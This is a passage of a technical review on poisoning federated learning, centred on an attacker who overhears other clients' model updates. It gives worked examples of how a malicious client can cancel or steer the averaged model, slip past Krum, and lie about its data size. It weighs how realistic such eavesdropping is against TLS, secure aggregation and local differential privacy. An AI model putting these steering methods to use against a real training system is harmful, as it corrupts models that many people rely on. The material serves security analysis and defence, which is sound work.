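# Poisoning federated learning with overheard model updates

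## Federated learning, poisoning and the attacker's knowledge

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on many parties' data without any of them handing that data over. Each party, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result to a central server. The server combines the results and sends the improved model back. A client may be a phone or a hospital. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists uses that include next-word prediction in Google's Gboard keyboard, the personalisation of Apple's Siri and credit rating for small firms at WeBank.

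The raw data stays with the clients, but the server cannot see how a client produced its update. A client can therefore damage the shared model for everyone by uploading an update that did not come from honest training, which is called poisoning. In one family of poisoning attacks, the attacker joins as an ordinary client, overhears the models that honest clients upload, and builds a malicious update from them. How much the overhearing helps depends on what the server does with the updates and on what the attacker could have worked out without it.

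### One round of federated averaging

The name and the standard algorithm, federated averaging, come from Google, where McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, set out a procedure that runs in rounds. At the start of a round the server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current global model $w_t$, which is a long list of numbers, the parameters. (One of the small image networks in their experiments had 1,663,370 of them.) Each selected client copies the model and runs stochastic gradient descent on it, meaning many small steps that each lower the error on a batch of its own examples. After a few passes over its data it has a local model $w_{t+1}^k$, which it uploads. The server then takes a weighted average:

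$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of training examples on client $k$, and $n$ is the total over the clients in the sum. The original pseudo-code sums over all clients, but only some train in a given round, so both the sum and the total should presumably include only the selected clients. The server broadcasts $w_{t+1}$ and the next round begins.

In some systems clients upload the local model, and in others only the local update, the difference $w_{t+1}^k - w_t$. The original federated averaging sends models, while two close relatives that Zhang and colleagues describe, FedSGD and FedOpt, send differences. The choice does not change the result of a plain average, because the averaging weights add up to one, and anyone who holds the global model can convert one into the other by adding or subtracting $w_t$. But it matters when measuring similarity between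 clients, because two local models both contain $w_t$ and can look nearly identical even when their updates point in quite different directions.

### One malicious client among five

Suppose a model has a single parameter, currently at 1.00, and five clients train it. Four of them are benign, hold 100 examples each, and return 1.10, 1.18, 1.22 and 1.30. Their average is 1.20, so training with only these four clients would raise the parameter by 0.20. The fifth client is malicious and returns a value of 0.20.

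If the malicious client reports 100 examples, as the others do, its weight is 100/500, or 0.2, and the new global model is 0.8 × 1.20 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 1.00. This is the value it started from, so the malicious client has cancelled the other four clients' updates. If it reports 400 examples, its weight is 400/800, or 0.5, and the new global model is 0.70, well below its starting value.

The basic protocol doesn't prevent a client from lying about how much data it has, because clients declare their own data sizes and nobody verifies them. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) distinguishes a client that has little data but claims a normal amount from one that has a normal amount but claims far more. *Data-Agnostic Model Poisoning against Federated Learning* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes an eavesdropping attacker whose weight depends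 on a claimed dataset that need not exist. A false data size doesn't increase a client's weight in every system. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, weight all clients equally in their benchmark.

An attacker who knows the other clients' contributions can choose the value of the average instead of only pushing it in a bad direction. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) gives the formula, which subtracts the others' weighted contributions from the target and divides the result by the attacker's own weight. To force the parameter to exactly zero in the case above, the attacker sends −4.8 at weight 0.2, but only −1.2 at weight 0.5. The same survey calls such knowledge usually unrealistic and describes a fallback, in which the attacker subtracts its own share from the last global model to get the sum of everyone else's. Any client can therefore estimate the others'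 total for the last round without overhearing their updates, but it still doesn't know the current round's total or the individual contributions.

### Kinds of poisoning

In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts its training examples, for instance by swapping labels, and then trains as usual. In model poisoning, it directly sets the values of the update it sends to the server. Model poisoning is stronger because a poisoned dataset cannot produce every possible update, which is why *Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) studies it. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) tested both kinds of attack against servers with defences. Data poisoning had limited success, but the paper's model poisoning attack raised the error rate of a handwritten-digit classifier from 0.11 to 0.75.

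Attacks also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack lowers accuracy on all inputs, while a targeted attack makes the model fail only on chosen inputs. The best-known targeted attack is a backdoor, which makes the model fail whenever a certain pattern appears in the input. Targeted attacks may need fewer malicious clients because their goal is narrower, according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019). Shejwalkar and Houmansadr regard untargeted attacks as the more severe threat because they can make a model useless. However, a general loss of accuracy is also easier to notice. The attacks described below are untargeted model poisoning unless otherwise stated.

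### Why honest updates differ

McMahan and colleagues call data IID (independent and identically distributed) if the training examples are assigned to clients at random, so that each client's error function matches the overall one in expectation. In non-IID data, a client's error function may be an arbitrarily bad approximation of the overall one. Real clients' data is mostly non-IID. In FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters that researchers use for federated learning experiments, each of 3,400 clients holds one person's handwriting, with about 227 samples on average and a standard deviation of about 89.

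Each client uses gradient descent to reduce the error on its own data. Clients with different data therefore move in different directions from the same global model, and several passes over the local data take each one further towards its own optimum before the server averages the models. As a result, the honest models are spread out. If the four benign clients above had returned 0.80, 1.05, 1.35 and 1.60, their average would still be 1.20, but a malicious 0.90 would look like one of them.

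Differences between clients' data help the attacker hide, and Shejwalkar and Houmansadr treat IID data as the hardest case for a poisoner. But these differences may also hinder an attacker who relies on a few overheard updates, because the more the clients differ, the less a handful of them reveals about the rest.

### Rules that limit abnormal updates

A single malicious client can corrupt the plain average, as the five-client case shows. Researchers responded with robust aggregation rules, often called "Byzantine-robust" after the distributed computing term for participants that may send anything.

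Krum selects one local model as the new global model. The server assumes that at most $c$ of the $m$ clients are malicious. Krum scores each model by adding up the squared distances to its $m-c-2$ nearest neighbours, and selects the model with the lowest score. With five clients and one assumed attacker, each score uses two neighbours. The malicious 0.20 scores about 1.77, while the honest 1.18 and 1.22 score 0.008 each, so Krum selects one of those two. If the attacker sends 1.11 instead, its score falls to 0.005, the best honest score is 0.0065, and Krum selects the malicious model. The parameter then rises by 0.11 in that round, whereas honest training would have raised it by 0.20.

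The trimmed mean works on each parameter separately. The server sorts the clients' values, drops the few largest and smallest, and averages the rest. If it drops one at each end, it removes the malicious 0.20 and the honest 1.30, and the result is 1.17. The result would still be 1.17 if the attacker had sent minus a million, so the attacker gains nothing by sending an extreme value instead of a moderately low one. The median, a third common rule, takes the middle of the clients' values for each parameter.

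A server can also reject any model whose distance from a reference point exceeds a set threshold. Li and colleagues assume such a server, which measures the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between each incoming model and the aggregated global model.

Under all of these rules, an attacker does best to look like an honest client while leaning in a harmful direction. This weakens the attack in any one round, but the effect accumulates over many rounds, which Fang and colleagues rely on. Real models also give the attacker more room than a single parameter would. Because Euclidean distance combines the differences across all parameters, a malicious model can match the honest ones almost everywhere and put its whole deviation into one coordinate. Bulyan, a rule that runs Krum repeatedly and then a form of trimmed mean, was designed to prevent this. The rules also work less well when honest clients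 disagree. *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (2026) notes in its review of the rules that some do well on IID data and worse on non-IID data.

### What the attacker knows

To look like an honest client one has to know roughly what honest clients look like. Fang and colleagues described an attacker's knowledge along two dimensions, the benign clients' data and models on the one hand and the server's aggregation rule on the other. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr crossed the two into four named types of adversary ("agr" is their abbreviation for the aggregation algorithm). Set against a finer scale of what the attacker sees, their terms leave gaps:

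| What the attacker has | Fang and colleagues | Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, rule known | Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, rule unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global model only | no term | no term | no term |
| Also the data and honest updates of compromised clients | partial knowledge | agr-only | agnostic |
| Also some benign clients' updates | no term | no term | no term |
| All benign clients' updates | full knowledge (includes their data) | agr-updates | updates-only |

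At the lowest level, the attacker can run fake clients that have no data. According to *PoisonedFL* (2024), the fake clients in one such attack, MPAF, send a magnified difference between the current global model and a random one.

At the next level of knowledge, the attacker controls real clients, first trains them honestly, and uses the resulting updates to estimate what the other clients are sending. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) describes a recent attack of this type, and some defence papers, including *FLAegis* (2025), assume an attacker who sees only the updates of fellow attackers. The estimate improves with the number of clients the attacker can pool. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) doubt that pooling is practical on a large scale, because experiments commonly give the attacker about 20% of the clients, which in a system of a million means coordinating 200,000 devices.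 Their attackers do not communicate, and each works from its own device and the global models it has received.

The strongest assumption about the attacker's knowledge is that the attacker sees everything. Hardly anyone defends this as realistic. Fang and colleagues use it to estimate an upper bound on the threat, and Shejwalkar and Houmansadr grant that it has limited practical significance. The "informed" test attackers in *PoCQ* (2026) receive every benign update, although no participant could obtain them all under the protocol being tested.

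The eavesdropper belongs on the third level, since it has some benign updates but none of the data behind them. It may or may not know the server's rule. Papers do not agree on what to call this level of knowledge. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, distinguish null, partial and complete knowledge, and the eavesdropper's would be partial. But Fang and colleagues use "partial" for an attacker with no benign updates, and *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) uses it for one that knows how many benign clients there are but nothing about what they upload. Zhang and colleagues classify attacks that use other clients' updates, whether obtained by eavesdropping or by collusion, as "omniscient", which overstates the knowledge of an attacker that has overheard only three clients out of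 fifty. Checking which updates the attacker holds in each paper is therefore safer than relying on the label.

### The attacker's problem

Li and colleagues state the eavesdropper's task as an optimisation problem. Write $w^a$ for the malicious model and $w^g$ for the global model that results once the server has averaged it in. The attacker solves

$$\max_{w^a} F(w^g) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(w^a, w^g) \le d_T$$

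where $F$ is the global loss (the clients' training errors, weighted by data size), $d$ is Euclidean distance and $d_T$ is a threshold that stands in for the server's scrutiny.

Some attacks do not try to maximise the loss. Fang and colleagues push the global model against the direction it would otherwise have taken, and Shejwalkar and Houmansadr push it as far as possible from the average of the honest updates. Distance is easier to compute than loss, but it is only a proxy for harm. In one of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's tests, on handwritten digits under Krum, a push directly opposite to the honest average improved the model's accuracy.

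The constraint is looser than it looks. Let $\bar w$ be the weighted average of the benign models and $\alpha$ the attacker's weight, so that $w^g = (1-\alpha)\bar w + \alpha w^a$. Rearranging gives

$$w^a - w^g = (1-\alpha)(w^a - \bar w), \qquad w^g - \bar w = \alpha\,(w^a - \bar w)$$

and hence the attacker can shift the global model by at most $\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\, d_T$ in a round. At weight 0.2 that is a quarter of the threshold, and at weight 0.5 it is all of it. A lone attacker among a thousand equally weighted clients gets about a thousandth.

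An attacker with a large weight in the average also moves the global model, the reference point for measuring distance, closer to its own model. In the five-client case with the inflated data-size claim, the global model lands at 0.70. The malicious model is then 0.50 away from it and the honest ones are 0.40, 0.48, 0.52 and 0.60 away, so a threshold that admits every honest client also admits the attacker. Krum, which compares clients with each other and ignores their claimed data sizes, would still reject the malicious model, which is at 0.20. Other tests may therefore catch a model that satisfies Li and colleagues' constraint.

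The attacker also cannot solve the problem as it stands. It would need the benign clients' data to evaluate $F$, so an attacker without data must use a substitute. To check the constraint, it needs $\bar w$ for the current round before the server has published anything. A client can compute $\bar w$ exactly if it overhears every benign model and knows the data sizes, but if it overhears only a few models, it has to estimate $\bar w$ from them.

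## How an attacker could see other clients' updates

### The radio-range assumption

Li and colleagues assume that the attacker is a registered client near the benign devices who passively records the models that "some (if not all)" of them upload by radio. They expect wireless systems to be the most exposed, because a radio transmission meant for the server also reaches every other receiver in range. In *Leverage Variational Graph Representation For Model Poisoning on Federated Learning*, a follow-up by much the same team, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024) say that anyone within a certain radius of a device can receive its signal. They add that the attack still works with a single overheard model, though less well.

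The eavesdropping client combines two roles that are usually separate, because it needs an outsider's access to traffic and a participant's right to upload. Raj and colleagues' table of adversaries lists intercepting communication under outsiders, while a malicious participant corrupts its own update and observes the global model. Other researchers also assume that one attacker can do both, without much argument. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, for example, lets its best-informed attacker intercept every benign client's upload on the way to the server, and justifies this by noting that earlier work commonly assumes it.

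Li and colleagues ran the experiments for both of their papers in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, on a single workstation. The results therefore measure what an attacker can do with overheard models, but not how easily the attacker could get them.

The need to be within range of other clients alone rules out many cases. Suppose a server picks 1,000 of a million phones at random for each round, and 20 phones are within the attacker's range. The server picks the attacker in one round out of 1,000, and in only about 2% of those rounds does it also pick one of the 20 neighbours, so the attacker could use a fresh overheard update about once in 50,000 rounds. The two papers' experiments use between 3 and 30 benign devices, all of which upload in every round. That looks more like a small local network, such as sensors in one building, than like federated training for a phone keyboard.

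### Receiving a signal and reading it

An attacker who intercepts another client's upload usually can't read it, because clients on the internet normally send data through Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind secure websites. The client and the server first agree on a secret key and then encrypt everything they exchange. An eavesdropper who records the signal sees when a client transmits and roughly how much, but the content looks random, so the eavesdropper can't average the upload with others or measure their similarity. *TLS/PKI Challenges and Certificate Pinning Techniques for IoT and M2M Secure Communications* (Díaz-Sánchez, Marín-Lopez and colleagues, 2019) describes TLS as the emerging de facto standard for end-to-end security, including on small connected devices.

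Li and colleagues accept that cryptography prevents eavesdropping "to some extent", but argue, citing three works, that existing techniques have shown that an attacker can decipher encrypted information from limited initial data. The 2024 paper repeats this argument with two of the three citations and adds that quantum computing makes the risk worse. The argument depends on what the cited works found.

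The oldest, *DROWN: Breaking TLS using SSLv2* (2016), describes an attack on TLS that exploits SSLv2, an obsolete predecessor that some servers still supported.

A session ticket lets a client reconnect to a server without repeating the whole key exchange. It contains the secrets of the earlier session, encrypted with a key that only the server should know. For *We Really Need to Talk About Session Tickets* (2023), Hebrok, Nachtigall and colleagues scanned many servers and found that some used weak keys, which would let a passive eavesdropper decrypt the traffic. Because of a flaw at AWS, Amazon's cloud service, this affected at least 1.9% of the servers behind the 100,000 most popular websites.

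This is evidence that someone can read TLS traffic without taking part in the connection. But the flaw was a mistake on particular servers, and AWS fixed it promptly, according to upb-syssec's *We Really Need to Talk About Session Tickets*, the researchers' own summary. Their next scan, of the top million sites, found three more vulnerable hosts, and a scan of the IPv4 address range in August 2022 found 189 servers with weak keys. TLS 1.3 also limits the damage because it allows a fresh key exchange on reconnection, after which a passive eavesdropper can no longer read the data.

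Much of the third work, the survey by Díaz-Sánchez and colleagues, concerns certificates and certificate pinning. A certificate is a digital document with which a server proves its identity, and pinning ties the server's name to the certificates or keys a client should expect. The main danger the survey addresses is impersonation. An attacker who compromises an authority that issues certificates can pose as the server, and the clients would then send their models directly to the attacker in readable form. This is an active attack on the connection, unlike listening nearby.

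The survey also discusses an older form of key exchange in which anyone who obtains the server's private key can decrypt both past and future sessions. Recent versions of TLS have removed it. Decrypting past sessions is a serious privacy problem but of little use to a poisoner, who has to read the models before the round ends. The same limit applies to the remark about quantum computers, because decrypting old recordings would come too late to poison the training they captured.

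The citations show that encryption sometimes fails, but not that an attacker can count on it failing for a given federated learning server, round after round. The attack relies on damage building up, and the experiments run for 100 rounds or more. The assumption is most plausible for cheap connected devices, which Díaz-Sánchez and colleagues say may get security updates late or never. A fault in the server could expose every client in range at once.

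### Other ways to obtain the updates

An attacker can avoid the encryption problem by controlling several clients, whose honest updates it can read directly. Each client also gives the attacker another upload, with its own weight in the average. Someone who could take over three devices would gain more by using them than by overhearing three of other people's devices. Overhearing is attractive only when it is much easier than taking over a device, and having to defeat TLS first removes most of that advantage.

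TLS protects a model only in transit. The server decrypts it, and so does any intermediate machine that handles uploads for the server, such as a gateway that combines the models from one site. Raj and colleagues note that a server can inspect individual updates unless secure aggregation prevents it. A leak from the server would reveal far more than a radio receiver could, however far apart the clients are. An attacker who controlled the server could change the global model directly and would not need a malicious client. The leak matters for an attacker who can read the server's records but not alter them, though those records may well arrive too late for the current round.

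Decentralised learning has no central server. Each client sends its model to its neighbours in a network and averages the models it receives from them. A malicious client doesn't have to intercept anything, because the protocol delivers its neighbours' models to it in readable form. Encryption doesn't prevent this, since the attacker is an intended recipient. With five clients, the attacker receives two models per round if the network is a ring and four if it is fully connected. This is probably the most natural setting for an attack built on other clients' updates, although the formulas from the previous section would need changing because there is no single global model to target. DMPA, a 2025 attack on decentralised learning, instead computes its malicious model from the differences among the models of several colluding attackers.

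In analog over-the-air aggregation, a wireless method, clients transmit at the same moment on the same frequency, with each parameter encoded as a signal strength. The signals add up on the way, so the server receives the sum directly, which saves bandwidth. A nearby eavesdropper also receives a mixture, in which closer clients count for more, and can isolate one client's update only if that client drowns out the others. The attacker must also transmit at the same time as everyone else, before it has heard anything. Li and colleagues worry about wireless systems because radio signals are broadcast, but with this method broadcasting makes the attack harder.

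### The upload deadline

Even a readable update is useful only if it arrives in time. In the algorithm that Li and colleagues give, each round runs as follows:

1. The benign clients train and upload their models, and the attacker overhears them.
2. The attacker trains a neural network on the overheard models and uses it to produce a malicious one.
3. The attacker uploads the malicious model.
4. The server averages all the models and broadcasts the result.

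The attacker has to complete all of step 2 after the last upload it wants to use and before the server stops accepting models. The algorithm and equations in the 2023 paper put the malicious upload in the same round as the overheard ones, although one sentence there puts it in the "next round". Li and colleagues state explicitly in 2024 that the malicious model distorts the current round's global model. Neither version of the attacker's optimisation problem includes a deadline, so both in effect assume that the server waits for the attacker's upload.

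In a small system where the server needs a model from every client, the attacker can wait to overhear the other clients' models and send its own last. This doesn't stand out much, since slow devices are common. If the server closes the round once enough clients have reported, the attacker has less time, and waiting for more models risks missing the round.

The computation can also be heavy. The 2024 attack compares every pair of model parameters. For the 1,663,370-parameter network that McMahan and colleagues trained, it would need a table of about 2.8 trillion entries, and decomposing the table exactly takes time proportional to the cube of the number of parameters. Li and colleagues use a faster approximation, and their experiments cover only 100 to 300 parameters. The 2023 attack compares clients instead of parameters, so its table is much smaller, but the attacker still has to train a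 network on the models in every round.

If the attacker misses the deadline, it still has the previous round's updates, but these can differ from the current ones. Suppose the four benign clients from the earlier example changed the parameter by 0.10, 0.18, 0.22 and 0.30 last round, an average of 0.20. This round the model has less left to learn, and the changes, which the attacker hasn't seen, are 0.04, 0.12, 0.16 and 0.24, an average of 0.14.

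Old information works quite well against plain averaging. An attacker with weight 0.2 tries to cancel the others' progress by sending −4 × 0.20 = −0.80, when the correct value is −4 × 0.14 = −0.56. The parameter therefore moves by 0.8 × 0.14 − 0.2 × 0.80 = −0.048 instead of staying still, and this slight backward movement still serves the attacker's purpose.

Against Krum, this error makes the attack fail for the round. With current knowledge, the attacker could send 0.05, close to the lowest honest value, and Krum would select it because its score of 0.005 is lower than the best honest update's 0.0065. Using last round's values, the attacker sends 0.11, which lies in the middle of the honest updates. Krum instead selects the honest 0.12, which scores 0.0017 against the attacker's 0.0026. Even if Krum had selected the attacker's value, the harm would have been small.

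Any client can already estimate the sum of the others' updates in the last round from the global model, so an attacker who overhears those updates after a delay additionally learns only the individual updates, and in particular how far apart they are. This spread probably changes slowly, so the attacker can use it to judge how large a deviation would go unnoticed. It is less useful when the server picks different clients each round, because the overheard clients may not take part in the next one.

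### Hiding individual updates with secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets the server compute the sum of the clients' updates without access to any individual update. The usual method masks each update with random numbers that cancel out when the server adds the updates together.

For example, two clients might have updates of 10 and 30, with all arithmetic wrapping around at 100, as on a clock with 100 hours. The clients agree on a random number that nobody else knows, say 75. The first client adds it to its update and sends 85. The second subtracts it and gets −45, which wraps around to 55. The server adds 85 and 55 to get 140, which wraps around to 40, the correct sum. An eavesdropper who sees only the 85 learns nothing about the first client's update, because every whole number from 0 to 99 is equally consistent with it.

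With more clients, every pair $i, j$ shares its own random number $m_{ij}$, called a mask. Client $i$, whose update is $x_i$, sends

$$y_i = x_i + \sum_{j>i} m_{ij} - \sum_{j<i} m_{ji} \pmod R$$

where $R$ is the number at which the arithmetic wraps around. Each mask appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so $\sum_i y_i = \sum_i x_i$ modulo $R$. Someone who overhears a few of the uploads gets random-looking numbers even if the TLS encryption has failed completely. Measuring how similar the clients are, on which both attacks by Li and colleagues depend, becomes impossible.

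Secure aggregation does not hide the sum of the updates. With two clients, either can subtract its own update from the sum to recover the other's, so the method protects an honest client only if at least one other honest client takes part. In the simple version above, a malicious client also knows the masks it shares with each of the others. If it could overhear every honest upload in readable form before sending its own, it could add them up, remove those masks and obtain the sum of the honest updates for the current round. Under plain averaging, knowing this sum would let the attacker set the global model to a value of its choice. Protocols designed to cope with clients that drop out also prevent this, because each client adds a second, private mask that the server can remove only after it has collected the uploads.

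Masking also prevents the server from inspecting individual updates. Krum, the trimmed mean and a distance threshold all need the individual models, so they can't work on a sum without further cryptography. If a malicious client sends −4.8 to pull the parameter to zero, its masked upload looks as random as everyone else's.

Secure aggregation prevents an eavesdropper from reading individual updates, but it also prevents the server from checking them. A malicious update then no longer has to resemble the honest ones, so a crude attack that uses no overheard information can do as much damage as a careful one. Secure aggregation may therefore make a less informed attacker more dangerous, unless each client also has to prove that its hidden update stays within certain limits.

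### Noise added by the clients

Clients can also blur their updates before sending them. Local differential privacy is the formal version of this. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* defines it as follows. A randomised procedure $\mathcal{M}$ satisfies $\epsilon$-local differential privacy if, for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$ that differ in one sample and any output $y$,

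$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(x)=y] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{M}(x')=y]$$

A small $\epsilon$ means the output reveals little about any single sample, but it requires more noise. Some protocols add the noise to the gradients during local training, while others randomise the finished parameters.

In LDP-FL, one protocol of the latter kind, a single overheard upload reveals little. The client replaces every parameter with one of two fixed values, chosen at random with probabilities that depend on the true value. For a parameter known to lie between −1 and 1, and $\epsilon = 1$, the two values are about 2.16 and −2.16. A client whose true value is 0.2 reports 2.16 with probability 0.546 and −2.16 otherwise. The average of many such reports is close to 0.2, but guessing even the sign of the true value from one report is barely better than a coin toss.

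Unlike TLS, this noise also obscures the update from parties that are allowed to see it, including the server and, in decentralised learning, the neighbours. It should make similarities between clients much harder to estimate from a few overheard models. It does not stop an attacker who overhears every upload from controlling a plain average, because the server averages the same noisy values that the attacker has read. The noise also makes honest updates more varied, so a malicious one is harder to detect. LDP-FL limits this because a client that reports anything other than the two permitted values exposes itself, although a malicious client can still choose which of the two to send.

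### Is this a realistic attacker?

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* that much poisoning research assumes attackers who could not exist in practice. Their main example is the share of clients that the attacker controls. Leading attacks assume up to 25%. The Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so controlling 25% of them would mean controlling 250 million phones. Two of the four authors work at Google, which runs one of the largest federated learning systems.

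After going through the possible combinations of goal, knowledge and capability, they consider only two kinds of attacker practical. One tampers with training data before training starts, without seeing the model. The other controls some clients, sees the global model and adapts its uploads as training goes on. The eavesdropping client is closest to the second kind, but it also needs a way to see other clients' updates.

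Shejwalkar and colleagues found that realistic numbers of malicious clients did much less damage than earlier papers had suggested. When 0.01% of clients sent poisoned models, accuracy under plain averaging fell from 83.4% to 73.4% on the FEMNIST handwriting data and from 86.6% to 82.9% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They describe this as highly robust, which is fair compared with claims that a single malicious client can stop training altogether, but ten percentage points is a large drop when only one client in 10,000 is malicious. Under robust aggregation, attacks by 1% of clients lowered accuracy by less than one point in most settings.

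Li and colleagues cite this paper in their review of earlier work, but the share of attackers in their experiments is well above its limits. A single attacker makes up 17% of the clients when there are five benign devices, and still 4% when there are 25. In one 2024 experiment, they used five attackers and three benign devices, so most of the clients were attackers.

The critique has less force for small systems. It distinguishes cross-device learning, with thousands to billions of clients, from cross-silo learning, with up to about a hundred organisations. One malicious client among 25 is a plausible share in cross-silo learning. But the organisations there are banks or hospitals bound by contracts and with professionally maintained software, so it is hard to imagine one sending a readable upload within radio range of a competitor. In cross-device learning, an attacker is more plausibly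 within radio range of other clients, but it makes up a tiny share of all clients, and the server rarely picks those nearby to take part in training.

More recent work hasn't settled the matter. The 2025 study of local differential privacy still assumes interception, while the attackers in Mouri and colleagues' 2026 paper don't need it. Conditions for an eavesdropping client are probably best in a small wireless network of poorly maintained devices, where a dozen or so clients all take part in every round and the server waits for the slowest, or in a decentralised network, where clients send each other their models anyway.

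## What a set of overheard updates reveals

### What any client can work out for itself

Once a round is over, every client can recover the average of the other clients' contributions without overhearing anything. Under plain averaging, it only has to solve $w^g = (1-\alpha)\bar w + \alpha w^a$ for the benign average $\bar w$, using the broadcast model $w^g$, its own upload $w^a$ and its weight $\alpha$:

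$$\bar w = \frac{w^g - \alpha w^a}{1-\alpha}$$

In the earlier five-client example, the attacker sent 0.20 at weight 0.2 and received 1.00, so the other four clients' updates averaged (1.00 − 0.04)/0.8 = 1.20. In *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (2018), Melis, Song and colleagues used this kind of subtraction to learn about other participants' training data.

The attacker needs some knowledge of the server to do this. It knows how many examples it claimed to have, but if the server doesn't reveal the total, the attacker has to guess $\alpha$. Some servers also multiply the average update by a learning rate before adding it to the old model, as does the system attacked in *Graph Representation-Based Model Poisoning on the Heterogeneous Internet of Agents* (Cai, Dong and colleagues, 2025). The attacker then has to divide the change in the global model by that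 rate before subtracting its own share. If the server doesn't select the attacker for a round, the attacker has nothing to subtract. *FedSecurity* (2023), a benchmark of attacks and defences, describes a passive adversary who takes the difference between two successive global models and tries to deduce training data from it.

The formula fails under the trimmed mean because the attacker can't tell which values the server dropped. Krum reveals more than plain averaging, because whenever it selects a benign client, every participant receives that client's model in full. The attacker can therefore collect individual benign models without a radio receiver, though each arrives a round late.

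### Three overheard clients

Suppose an attacker overhears three benign clients with equal weights, and their updates to a three-parameter model are as follows:

| | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Parameter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client A | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Client B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Client C | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Mean | 1.67 | 3.33 | 1.00 |
| Range | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 | 0 to 2 |

An attacker that overheard no updates could still calculate the row of means, but only after the global model changed. If it sent (1, 2, 1) as a fourth client of equal weight, the global model would change by (1.5, 3, 1). Subtracting a quarter of the attacker's update from that change and dividing the result by three quarters gives the means, (1.67, 3.33, 1.00). An eavesdropper has these means before it uploads, so it can use them in its own update.

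Only the eavesdropper sees the rest of the table. The updates (5, 0, 3), (0, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 0) have the same mean as those of A, B and C but are much further apart. A malicious (4, 1, 0) would fit in among them, but its first two values are outside the range of A, B and C's updates. Someone who knows only the mean can't tell which set of updates produced it.

The individual updates also show that every client changed parameter 2 by exactly twice as much as parameter 1. The mean can't show this, because the more scattered set has a mean with the same 1:2 ratio even though none of its clients that changed either parameter did so in that ratio. A participant that saw the ratio in the average round after round might come to suspect a pattern. The eavesdropper sees it in a single round, although with only three clients it could be a coincidence.

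Such patterns can come from the data. In their 2023 experiments, Li and colleagues trained support vector machines, which in their basic form are linear classifiers with one parameter per pixel. Apart from a term that shrinks all parameters slightly, an image changes each parameter in proportion to the brightness of the corresponding pixel. If one pixel is twice as bright as its neighbour in every image, its parameter changes by twice as much at every client. In real images, neighbouring pixels tend to be bright or dark together, so their parameters should tend to change together.

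### Similar clients and similar parameters

Both of the attacks by Li and colleagues measure these patterns with cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists, and the bottom is the product of the lists' lengths as vectors. The value is 1 if the lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

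The 2023 attack compares clients by comparing rows of the table. The cosine similarity of A and B is (2×1 + 4×2 + 1×2)/(4.58 × 3) = 0.87. A and C score 0.98, and B and C score 0.75. These scores are the edges of the client graph, and they show that A and C trained in almost the same direction while B differed somewhat.

The 2024 attack compares parameters by comparing their columns. Parameter 1 has the values (2, 1, 2) across the three clients and parameter 2 has (4, 2, 4), so their similarity is 1.00. Parameter 3, with (1, 2, 0), has a similarity of 0.60 with each of them. These similarities are the edges of the parameter graph. The formula Li and colleagues print in 2024 uses the length of the first column twice in the denominator, instead of the length of each column once. This is presumably a misprint, since the text calls the result a cosine similarity.

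The two graphs reveal different irregularities. The update (1, 4, 1) lies within every range in the table but breaks the 1:2 ratio. Its similarities to A, B and C are 0.98, 0.86 and 0.95, as high as those between the benign clients, so it does not stand out in the client graph. But adding it to the table as a fourth row lowers the similarity between parameters 1 and 2 from 1.00 to 0.96.

The update (−2, −4, −1), by contrast, is client A's update reversed. It would undo A's training, but it keeps the 1:2 ratio between parameters 1 and 2, so their similarity stays at exactly 1.00. It is immediately obvious in the client graph, where its similarities are −1.00, −0.87 and −0.98. Whether an update preserves the relations between parameters therefore doesn't show whether it is harmful.

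The parameter graph helps an attacker only if the server checks how parameters vary together, and the common rules don't. The trimmed mean treats each parameter separately. A distance threshold would also accept (1, 4, 1), because with four equally weighted clients this update is 0.71 from the average, as close as A and closer than B or C. Li and colleagues justify their design by pointing to defences that use graph neural networks or probabilistic graph models, which they expect to detect when a malicious model lacks the usual correlations. Against a server without such a defence, the attacker may need only the means and ranges.

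Whatever method the attacker uses to turn either graph into a malicious model, the quality of the similarities limits how well that model can work.

### Cosine similarity and correlation

Li and colleagues call what they extract "feature correlation". In statistics, correlation measures whether two quantities rise and fall together, and to calculate it one first subtracts each quantity's mean:

$$\rho(u,v) = \cos(u-\bar u,\; v-\bar v)$$

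Neither attack does this, which can change the result considerably. Suppose one parameter has the values 0.50, 0.51 and 0.49 in three clients' models, and another has 0.20, 0.19 and 0.21. Whenever one is above its mean, the other is below its own mean by the same amount, so their correlation is −1. Their cosine similarity is 0.998, because both lists consist of positive numbers that barely vary. A parameter graph built from cosines would show the two parameters behaving almost identically, even though they vary in opposite directions.

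The problem is worse for whole local models than for updates, because all local models contain the same global model. Suppose the updates in the table started from a global model of (10, 10, 10). The uploaded models are then (12, 14, 11), (11, 12, 12) and (12, 14, 10):

| | Cosine, updates | Cosine, whole models | Correlation, either |
|---|---|---|---|
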